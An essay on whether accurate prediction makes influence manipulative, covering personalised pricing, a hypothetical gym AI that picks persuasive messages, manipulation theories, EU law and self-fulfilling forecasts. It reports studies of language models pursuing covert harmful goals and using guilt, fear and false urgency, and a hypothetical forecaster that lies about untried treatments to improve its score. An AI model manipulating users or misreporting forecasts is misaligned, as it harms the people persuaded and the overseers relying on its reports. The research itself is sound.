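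A customer can benefit from being predicted if she is willing to walk away. Suppose an app is worth $100 to her, but she would refuse to pay more than $60 because she would consider it a rip-off. If the seller's model predicts this, she gets the app for $60. If the model wrongly predicts that she would pay $100, the seller charges that much and she refuses, but she loses nothing because the app is worth only $100 to her. A customer who would pay $100 gets the lower price only if the model is wrong about her. Refusing to pay more than $60 is therefore the better policy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

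She also has an ordinary causal reason to refuse if the seller uses today's refusal to set tomorrow's price. But a seller with many customers might keep charging her $100 so that others don't learn to refuse. And if the product is something she needs today, such as medicine, she may be unable to refuse, and the model may predict that.

Some places require sellers to disclose that they personalise prices. Since 2022, European Union rules have required traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. A 2025 New York law requires many businesses to state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. A customer who reads such a notice learns that the seller has made a forecast about her, which she needs to know before she can exploit the forecast. The seller doesn't have to disclose what the forecast was, or what it would have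 charged a more stubborn customer.

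## Does accurate prediction make influence manipulative?

A seller that can forecast the most a customer will pay may also be able to forecast what will persuade her to buy. Suppose a gym wants a woman to sign a two-year contract. Its AI writes 1,000 messages, all of them true, forecasts how she would respond to each, and sends the one most likely to make her sign. One message says that the gym is six minutes from her office, and another says that 14 of her colleagues are members. The AI sends the one that says regular exercise lowers the risk of the heart disease that killed her father.

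People who care about each other also forecast responses and choose their words accordingly, though many people would find it sinister when the gym does this with an AI. A friend who thinks the woman should exercise more knows that statistics bore her and that she likes company, so he tells her which of her colleagues go to the gym. A doctor with bad news thinks of several accurate ways to put it and picks the one she expects her patient to take in without panicking. If the gym is manipulating the woman but the friend and the doctor are not manipulating anyone, then either the AI's forecasts are accurate enough to make the influence manipulative, or the gym's case differs in some other way.

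### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The woman can read the gym's message, but she can't see the 999 others that the AI rejected or the forecasts it used to choose this one. Better prediction makes influence easier to hide. If the AI knows that she makes impulsive decisions on Sunday evenings but she doesn't know this herself, she has no reason to be suspicious of a message that arrives then.

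But the doctor doesn't tell her patient about the phrasings she rejected either, and few people would call her manipulative. Influence can also be manipulative without being hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a "roach motel", a service that makes cancelling so tedious that customers give up, even though they can see what the company is doing. He also worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence would shift some of the burden of fighting it from the manipulators to their victims, who would have to learn to spot it.

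People do seem to resist manipulation better when they can spot it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the model's tactics and revealed its objective during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards that objective than those of people without the interface. This doesn't establish that secrecy is what makes influence manipulative, because anyone who learns that an adviser is working against her has a good reason to discount the advice.

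On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. The message about the woman's father would be manipulative if it frightened her into signing before she thought about it, while the one about the gym's location probably wouldn't be. Klenk objects that people often accept what others tell them without deliberating, and that this usually isn't manipulation. Peer pressure can also be manipulative without bypassing reason, since someone who gives in may have thought carefully about the consequences of refusing.

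An accurate forecast is poor evidence that the AI is bypassing a person's reasoning. Someone who always compares prices and takes the cheapest suitable contract is easy to predict because she deliberates well. The AI could be nearly certain that she would sign up for a gym after learning that it costs half as much as her current one.

Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's intention to trick people into a mistake, such as believing something false, wanting something inappropriate or feeling more fear than the danger warrants. A true message can be manipulative in this sense. Suppose the AI picks "Your first three months cost only €10 each" because it predicts that the woman will assume the price stays low. A gym that knows this and sends the message anyway is tricking her. Accurate prediction can identify the mistake each customer is most likely to make.

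But the gym's managers may not know why the message works. Klenk uses a similar case against Noggle's account. Some website software tests different designs on visitors and automatically adopts the most effective one. That design may be manipulative even though nobody intended to trick anyone. The gym's AI uses forecasts instead of tests, but if it is good at predicting signatures, it will also find messages that cause mistakes that benefit the gym, whether or not anyone asks it to.

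Klenk himself thinks that manipulators are indifferent to people's reasons, and Gorin has defended a related view. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer's choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The gym's AI would have sent any other message that scored higher, so it manipulates her even if the message it sent is the best argument for joining. The friend and the doctor aren't manipulative on this account. The friend mentions her colleagues because company is a reason for her to go, and the doctor chooses words that will help her patient understand his situation.

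Good forecasts make it easier to influence people while being indifferent to their reasons. A salesman who can't forecast how a customer will respond has to guess what will persuade her, and his best guess is often a good reason to buy. If he can forecast her response, he can choose a pitch that will work without having to think about her reasons at all.

The indifference account seems to count some ordinary behaviour as manipulative. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview wants to make a good impression, not to reveal a reason for hiring her, but this hardly seems manipulative. The account may also miss manipulators who are sincere. A mother who makes her adult son feel terrible about moving abroad may believe she is showing him a reason to stay.

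Each of these accounts has counterexamples, but none includes forecast accuracy in its definition of manipulation. Accuracy makes it easier to hide an influence, exploit a mistake or ignore someone's reasons, but also to find an argument they would be glad to have heard.

### Does certainty change anything?

If the AI's forecasts were certain to be right, the influence they gave it would depend on how much the woman's response varied from message to message. If she would sign in response to k of the 1,000 messages, a message picked at random would succeed with probability k/1,000. Perfect forecasts would raise that probability to 1 as long as k was at least 1. If k were 500, they would double the chance that she signs. If k were 1, they would raise it from one in a thousand to certainty, and whether she joined the gym would be entirely up to the AI. But if k were 1,000, she would sign whatever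 the AI sent, and if k were 0, no message would work. In both cases the AI would predict her perfectly but have no influence over her.

Theologians have long debated a more extreme case. Molinism, named after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, holds that God knows what every possible person would freely do in any circumstances, and uses this knowledge to decide whom to create and in what circumstances. God thereby controls what people do without forcing them. Bergmann (2024) explains in *Modest Molinism* that God doesn't choose what people would freely do. If someone wouldn't freely do something in any circumstances, God can't get her to do it freely, just as the AI can do nothing when k is 0.

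The philosopher Dean Zimmerman objects that nobody could be free if God could control every possible action of every possible person in this way. He is tempted to say that freedom rules out being under someone else's complete control, but admits he can't prove it. Bergmann, following Thomas Flint, replies that a person in these circumstances could still have done something else, and if she had, what God knew about her would have been different. He also doubts that the extent of the control matters. In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus seems to know that a man will give up his donkey if the disciples say the right words. Bergmann thinks that if that man acts freely, so would someone whose every action God had arranged in the same way.

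Climenhaga and Rubio (2022) disagree. They argue that people would lack free will if Molinism were true, because the facts God knows and the circumstances he chooses would fully explain what a person does, including everything she does leading up to it.

But someone can act freely and still be manipulated. A mother may freely send money to a fraudster posing as her son, and the fraudster still wrongs her. Bergmann also treats freedom and manipulation as separate questions. He points out that the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, and he sees nothing wrong with control by a God who wants what is good for people. He compares this to parents steering their children's choices, though he accepts that even well-meaning parents can go too far. By this standard, the friend does nothing wrong by mentioning her colleagues, but it would be wrong for him to start arranging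 her whole life.

Other cases in the free will debate involve more than foreknowledge. *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem* (2022) discusses the Pharaoh in Exodus, whom God fills with emotions he can't overcome. In *Living without Free Will*, Derk Pereboom (2001) imagines neuroscientists who directly control how a man called Plum reasons, and make him so selfish that he commits murder. In a second case, they program him at the start of his life. In a third, his community trains him to be selfish, and in a fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible for the murder in the first case, and that no difference between the cases is large enough to make him responsible in the last. Philosophers who believe people can be responsible in such a world reject at least one of these claims.

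The gym's AI is more like the friend than the neuroscientists, since it works with desires the woman already has. Nobody predicts or manipulates the ordinary Plum. If Pereboom is right, Plum isn't responsible, because causes beyond his control determined what he did, and it wouldn't matter whether anyone had forecast it.

Certainty about the outcome makes the sender of a message more responsible for it. A gym that sends everyone the same advertisement can say that it left the decision to its customers. It has much less of an excuse if it sends a message knowing that it will make a particular woman sign a contract she can't afford, and that another message wouldn't.

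### What the forecast is for

Suppose the AI can forecast equally well whether people will sign and whether they will be glad of it a year later. For two of its messages, it forecasts the following results for 100 people like the woman.

| Message | Sign | Sign and are glad a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise lowers the risk of the disease that killed her father | 40 | 20 |
| The gym is six minutes from her office | 30 | 27 |

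An AI that wants as many signatures as possible sends the message about her father. If her friend had the same forecasts, he would send the one about the gym's location. Their predictions would be equally accurate, so accuracy can't be what makes one of them manipulative. That depends on what they use the predictions for, and whether they would send a message even if they knew it worked by confusing or frightening her.

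Accurate prediction can be used to manipulate people, but it isn't wrong in itself. It can make manipulation much more common, because a fraudster with good forecasts needs less skill, and a company can exploit thousands of different fears without any employee knowing what they are. Better forecasts would also help doctors avoid frightening their patients.

The woman might object to the gym knowing how her father died, but that is an objection about privacy, and it would apply even if the forecasts were useless. She could also doubt that being glad later is a good enough test, because an AI might learn to choose messages that leave people content with bad contracts.

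### How much forecasting adds today

The value of the AI's forecasts depends partly on how much the messages differ in their effect on the woman. Suppose her chances of signing after each message follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the AI's forecasts have a correlation of ρ with these chances. Choosing the message with the highest forecast out of 1,000 raises her chance of signing by about 3.2ρσ on average, compared with an average message. If an average message has a 20 percent chance of success and σ is 5 percentage points, perfect forecasts would raise this chance to about 36 percent, and forecasts with a correlation of 0.4 would raise it to about 26 percent.

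*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict changes of belief. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, such as making people depend on AI or take financial risks. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read the conversation and the first rating and predicted the second. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

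These predictions were still imprecise. GPT-4o's were the best, with a typical error of 20 points, but predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models. The models also had an easier task than the gym's AI, because they could read people's replies to the arguments, while the gym's AI must forecast before the woman has seen anything. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 can't move up much. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so newer systems may do better.

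It also isn't clear that a message's effect varies much from person to person. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that tailoring political messages added little to generic ones that were already persuasive, and a larger study of political conversations in 2025 found only small effects from tailoring. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these results conflict partly because researchers personalise messages in different ways. If the effects are usually small, the gym might do nearly as well by testing its messages on a group of people and sending everyone the one that works best.

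AI systems can already be very persuasive without good forecasts of individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

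The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If its advantage had come from reading people well, it should have kept more of that advantage under the limit. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were inaccurate.

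In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p, compared with a conversation about something else. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a company that only needs a signature doesn't need the effect to last.

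Openly manipulative tactics may add less to a model's persuasiveness than one would expect. Akbulut and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. They told the model to pursue a covert goal, and for some participants they also told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Other participants read cards that favoured one side. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it hadn't. With either instruction, the model changed more minds than the cards, and the difference between the two instructions wasn't significant. In conversations about investments and food supplements, the instruction to manipulate made the model more effective on some measures.

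Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups was correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. But if guilt and fear do make people harder to persuade, an AI that chose messages only by their predicted effect would use them less than a pushy salesman does. On Klenk's account, the AI would still be manipulative, because it would avoid these appeals only to get more signatures.

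### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

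The Act doesn't mention using predictions to choose messages, so the gym's AI would break the law only if it met all the conditions of one of these bans. It probably doesn't, because the message about the woman's father is true and she can read it, and a two-year contract at €40 a month would cost her €960, which for most people isn't significant harm. An AI that sold high-interest loans might break the law if it had learned to offer them to people in debt on the day their rent was due. That could count as exploiting their economic situation, even if every message was true.

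A company might argue that it had no manipulative purpose because it didn't know why its messages worked. This defence may fail, since the ban covers effects as well as aims. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can also count as manipulative if it learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to.

Small harms are harder to deal with. A thousand gyms that each cost their customers a few hundred euros could do a lot of damage without causing any one person significant harm. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the damage a chatbot can do over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, although it covers harms that accumulate. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI protects them much, because they may become attached to it anyway.

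EU consumer law may be more useful to the woman, because it prohibits misleading omissions and undue influence without requiring significant harm. The message about the €10 months could be illegal if it left out the later price. To show that the AI was choosing messages because they confused people, a regulator would probably need the 999 messages the AI didn't send and its forecasts for them. The regulator could then check whether the AI had passed over a clearer message for one more likely to get a signature.

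## What happens when people are told the prediction?

Suppose the woman finds out that the gym's AI gives her a 95 percent chance of signing, and she is so annoyed that she walks away. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks readers to imagine making this a policy, so that whenever someone announces what you will do, you do something else. It is hard to see what could stop you, even if the forecaster knew all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe. But if those facts determine what you will do, a forecaster who knew them should be able to predict it correctly.

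A person who learns a prediction of her choice can do the opposite. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Michael Scriven raised it in the 1960s, in a version where nobody tells the person the forecast. She works it out by repeating the forecaster's calculation, and then does the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict her choice even in principle. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that he had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what she will do, which includes her attempt to work out the forecast, so each side's task grows with the other's computing power. If the forecaster finishes and she doesn't, she never learns the forecast and it is right. Against a superhuman predictor, she would presumably run out of time.

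A person who is told the prediction can make it wrong without calculating anything, by doing the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". Such a box is easy to build, and more speed or knowledge would not help a predictor get the color right if it had to reveal its prediction to the box.

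Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the problem as equations. Let P be the forecast and A the act, each either 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A, but a contrarian who hears it does the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would then require P = not-P, which has no solution. If the forecaster announces 0 whenever no answer works, anyone who knows this, including the forecaster, knows that the contrarian will choose 1. The forecaster could write 1 on a slip of paper, lock it in a drawer, and be right. The paradox therefore limits what the forecaster can correctly announce to the contrarian, but not what it can know. Newcomb's predictor avoids the problem because the opaque box hides its prediction.

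Ismael also thinks there is a limit on knowledge, because a forecaster inside the universe could never be sure it had accounted for everything that might interfere. But this limit doesn't rule out a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time.

The paradox doesn't prove that people have free will, since the box with the lights can defy forecasts as well as a person can. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that hearing a forecast gives a person "take-it-or-leave-it control" over it. But someone who always defies forecasts has less control than this suggests, because anyone who knows she is a contrarian, and doesn't mind making a false forecast, can get her to vote yes by announcing that she will vote no.

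### When a forecast survives being heard

Most people react less sharply than this, and a forecast can be a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose an employer tells the man who works from home the probability p that he will pad his hours this week. The higher the number, the more it embarrasses him, so his actual chance of padding them is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the employer announces 90 percent, the chance is 36 percent. If it announces 36 percent, the chance is about 68 percent. A forecast that remains correct after he has heard it is a fixed point, which here means that

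p = 0.9 − 0.6p,

so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625. If the employer announces 56.25 percent, the forecast is right. This is the one-person counterpart of a performatively stable model.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic ones, showed that if people's reactions are continuous, some forecast will remain correct after it is announced. To prove this for a single probability, let f(p) be the chance of the act after p is announced. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p.

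Even a contrarian has a fixed point if she reacts gradually, meaning that some forecast remains correct after she hears it. If announcing a probability p that she will do something makes her actual probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 50 percent is correct. But that forecast predicts her action no better than a coin toss, and the 56.25 percent forecast for the man isn't much more informative. A forecaster can sometimes remain correct only by giving little information about what the person will do.

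When people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there can be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct after people react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast for these patients is right, because 90 percent die if the forecast is 70 percent or lower, and 20 percent die if it is higher. A system that keeps learning from the results would move its forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the smallest average error is exactly 70 percent, which denies these patients the care that would save most of them.

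There can also be several fixed points. Suppose encouragement helps a student so much that her chance of finishing a course is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance her college announces. The college's forecast would be accurate if it announced 0, 50 or 100 percent. It can therefore choose which of these three chances she has without making an inaccurate forecast, and no one could tell from its accuracy that it had a choice.

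*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that prediction-market odds can become self-fulfilling if donors and journalists treat them as a sign of which candidates are viable. After the US presidential debate in June 2024, the market odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 percent to about 50 percent within a day. But donors and journalists had seen the debate too, so the rise doesn't show that the odds influenced anyone. Nechepurenko also acknowledges that the evidence on how public forecasts affect behaviour is mixed.

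To find a fixed point, a forecaster has to know how people react to forecasts, and it may not be able to learn this from ordinary records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, considers predictions that can affect the outcomes they predict, such as a bank's forecasts of default. If the bank's model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, the bank generally can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. It could if it recorded every prediction and either added some randomness to them or, in some cases, rounded them into a few bands, so that nearly identical people got different ones. But when people hear the forecasts, adding randomness means telling some of them a number other than the forecaster's real estimate.

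### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A predictor can reveal its prediction without announcing it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she sees the million, she knows what the predictor predicted.

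The predictor forecasts what a person would do if she saw the million in the second box. If it had to forecast what she would actually do, a contrarian could prove it wrong by taking both boxes when the second was full and only the second when it was empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor foresees that the contrarian would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the second box empty. Her choice after seeing the empty box can't make that forecast false.

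Now suppose she sees the million. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, as before. So does evidential decision theory (EDT), because her choice gives her no further evidence about contents she can already see. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends leaving the $1,000, because the predictor worked out her response to two full boxes before it filled them, and she is now computing that same response. If that response were to take both, the predictor would almost certainly have left the second box empty.

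Someone who would leave the small prize gets $1,000,000 if the predictor is right about her. If it is wrong, she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. Someone who would take both gets $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Everyone gets at least $1,000, and the amounts above that are the same as in Parfit's hitchhiker. Leaving the small prize is therefore the better policy once accuracy passes the same threshold, just over 50 percent.

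The obvious objection is that she can see the million and will get it whatever she does, so leaving the $1,000 only makes her poorer. She can't even take her choice as a good sign, as a one-boxer in the original problem can. FDT's reasoning depends on the possibility that the box might have been empty, although she can see that it isn't. FDT's defenders can reply that people who would take the extra $1,000 hardly ever see the million, which leads back to the dispute about the hitchhiker. The objection is weaker if the predictor simulates people in detail, because the million she sees might then be part of the simulation.

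Telling people about favourable forecasts can therefore harm the forecaster. If the employer tells the man that it gave him the better contract because it expects him to be honest, he loses EDT's reason for being honest, like the borrower who already has her loan. But he may feel he should live up to the employer's trust.

### Telling people how generous they will be

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested how people respond to forecasts of their own generosity. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. They trained a classifier on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict, from facts such as age, income and religion, whether a person would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. 754 American and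 British participants then decided how to divide £2, some of them after seeing their own forecast. In Naito and Shirado's five-round study, by contrast, participants learned each forecast only after choosing.

Showing people a forecast made them less generous. They gave 31.5 percent of the money on average, compared with 35.8 percent for people who saw no forecast. Showing the forecasts did not clearly make them less accurate, as there was no significant change in how far gifts fell outside the predicted range.

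Gorny and colleagues had expected a different result: that reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom, would lead people to do something other than what the AI predicted. This may have happened with some participants. Among those who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire, seeing a forecast moved gifts about 3.8 percentage points further below the predicted range. Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others, in which people chose between designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. People defied the predictions more often when told that the test was moderately or highly accurate than when told that its accuracy was low.

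For the other participants, the forecast may have made giving less seem acceptable. Someone who planned to give half of the 200 points, and then read that people like her were expected to give "between 51 and 100", might have decided that 51 was enough. Among people whose gifts fell within the predicted range, those who saw no forecast gave 46.8 percent and those who saw one from the AI gave about 5 points less. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the forecast may also have affected whose gifts fell within the range.

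For a third group, a human overseer decided in advance whether participants would see the AI's forecasts. People whose overseer withheld the forecast gave the least, about 29 percent, but this wasn't significantly less than the roughly 32 percent given by people whose overseer approved it. Only one overseer withheld forecasts, and those participants read that this "expert" hadn't found the tool helpful. They may have been reacting to that message or to feeling that someone was keeping something from them.

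The classifier was also a poor predictor. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, which the researchers described to participants as 85 percent better than a random guess. But about 70 percent of the decisions in its data fell in the middle range, so always predicting the middle range would have been more accurate. If a forecaster had already been right about people many times, they might resist it more strongly, or they might stop trying to resist.

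### Medical forecasts that help cause the harm

A forecast can change what happens to a patient even if only her doctor hears it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre uses each tumour's growth rate to predict who will survive six months, and treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the people it could help most.

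Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50 percent of them survive for six months with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 percent survive either way. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model separates a group with a 50 percent survival rate from one with a 70 percent rate. If the patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting it, the rates become 30 and 70 percent. The model's AUC, its chance of ranking a survivor above a patient who died, then rises from about 0.60 to 0.70, so the model looks better because more patients with fast-growing tumours die.

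The cancer centre is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. The treatment may be futile for those patients, so the scores aren't necessarily harmful, but their accuracy can't show whether they are. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a useful model may even become less accurate once doctors use it. For example, if doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one. And if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it can't have changed anybody's outcome.

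Giving a separate forecast for each treatment would help. A patient who hears she has a 30 percent chance of surviving six months may think nothing can be done. If she hears that her chance is 50 percent with radiotherapy and 30 percent without, she can ask for radiotherapy. These forecasts don't depend on which treatment she gets, so announcing them can't make them false in the same way.

Hudson points out that this creates a new problem if the forecaster's reward depends on its accuracy. In the intensive care unit, nobody can check the forecast for the option the unit didn't choose. A forecaster could claim that more than 90 percent of patients would die even with the extra care. The unit would then withhold the care, and the forecaster would get a good score for correctly predicting that 90 percent would die without it. An honest forecaster would get a worse score, because individual deaths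 are harder to predict when the death rate is 20 percent than when it is 90 percent.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than its rivals. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because its rivals' predictions become more accurate too. If one forecaster lies about the extra care, another can give the true figure of 20 percent. The unit will then provide the care, and the liar will lose points. Hudson proves that under this scoring the unit makes the best choice in every equilibrium. The main proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a toy environment.

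### Should people see the forecasts about them?

A person can't challenge a forecast she doesn't know about. If a lender turns her down because its records include the debt of a stranger with the same name, she can have the mistake corrected only if she learns what the forecast was based on. Disclosure also exposes hidden influence, which some philosophers consider the mark of manipulation. If the woman knew that the gym had chosen its message from 1,000 options because of her father's death, she could discount it.

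The number alone doesn't help the borrower or the woman much. The borrower needs to know which records the lender used, and the woman needs to know how the gym used its forecasts. Telling her only that she is 95 percent likely to sign mostly gives her something to obey or defy. It may also be a sales tactic, since the gym would have an incentive to announce whichever number made her most likely to sign.

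The best time to disclose a forecast depends on what it could still affect. An applicant who has been refused a loan should hear the forecast immediately, because it can't influence whether she repays a loan she didn't get. Telling a borrower who has just got a loan that she has a 30 percent chance of default could discourage her, or make default seem normal. If the lender waits until she has finished repaying, she and any regulator can still check how accurate its forecasts are, but she needs to see the reasons for a high interest rate at the start, while she can still contest it.

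Institutions often worry that people will game a rule if they know it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that hiding the rule can backfire. In the paper's model, an institution such as a university judges applicants one at a time and revises its rule as it learns. If it hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it.

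Hiding the rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, it multiplies that number by roughly the largest number of different kinds of applicant who could make themselves look the same. If an applicant can see that no change she could make would get her accepted, she has no reason to change anything, so the university sees what she is really like. If she has to guess the current rule from old ones, she may change her application anyway, and the university learns less from it.

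These are worst-case results, so hiding the rule might do little harm in practice. They also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly once applicants had responded to it. A university that already had this rule and kept to it would make no mistakes, even if it never announced the rule. The model doesn't cover complete secrecy, since its applicants always know the earlier rules. It also counts only the university's mistakes, not what applicants spend trying to satisfy a rule that the university has already dropped.
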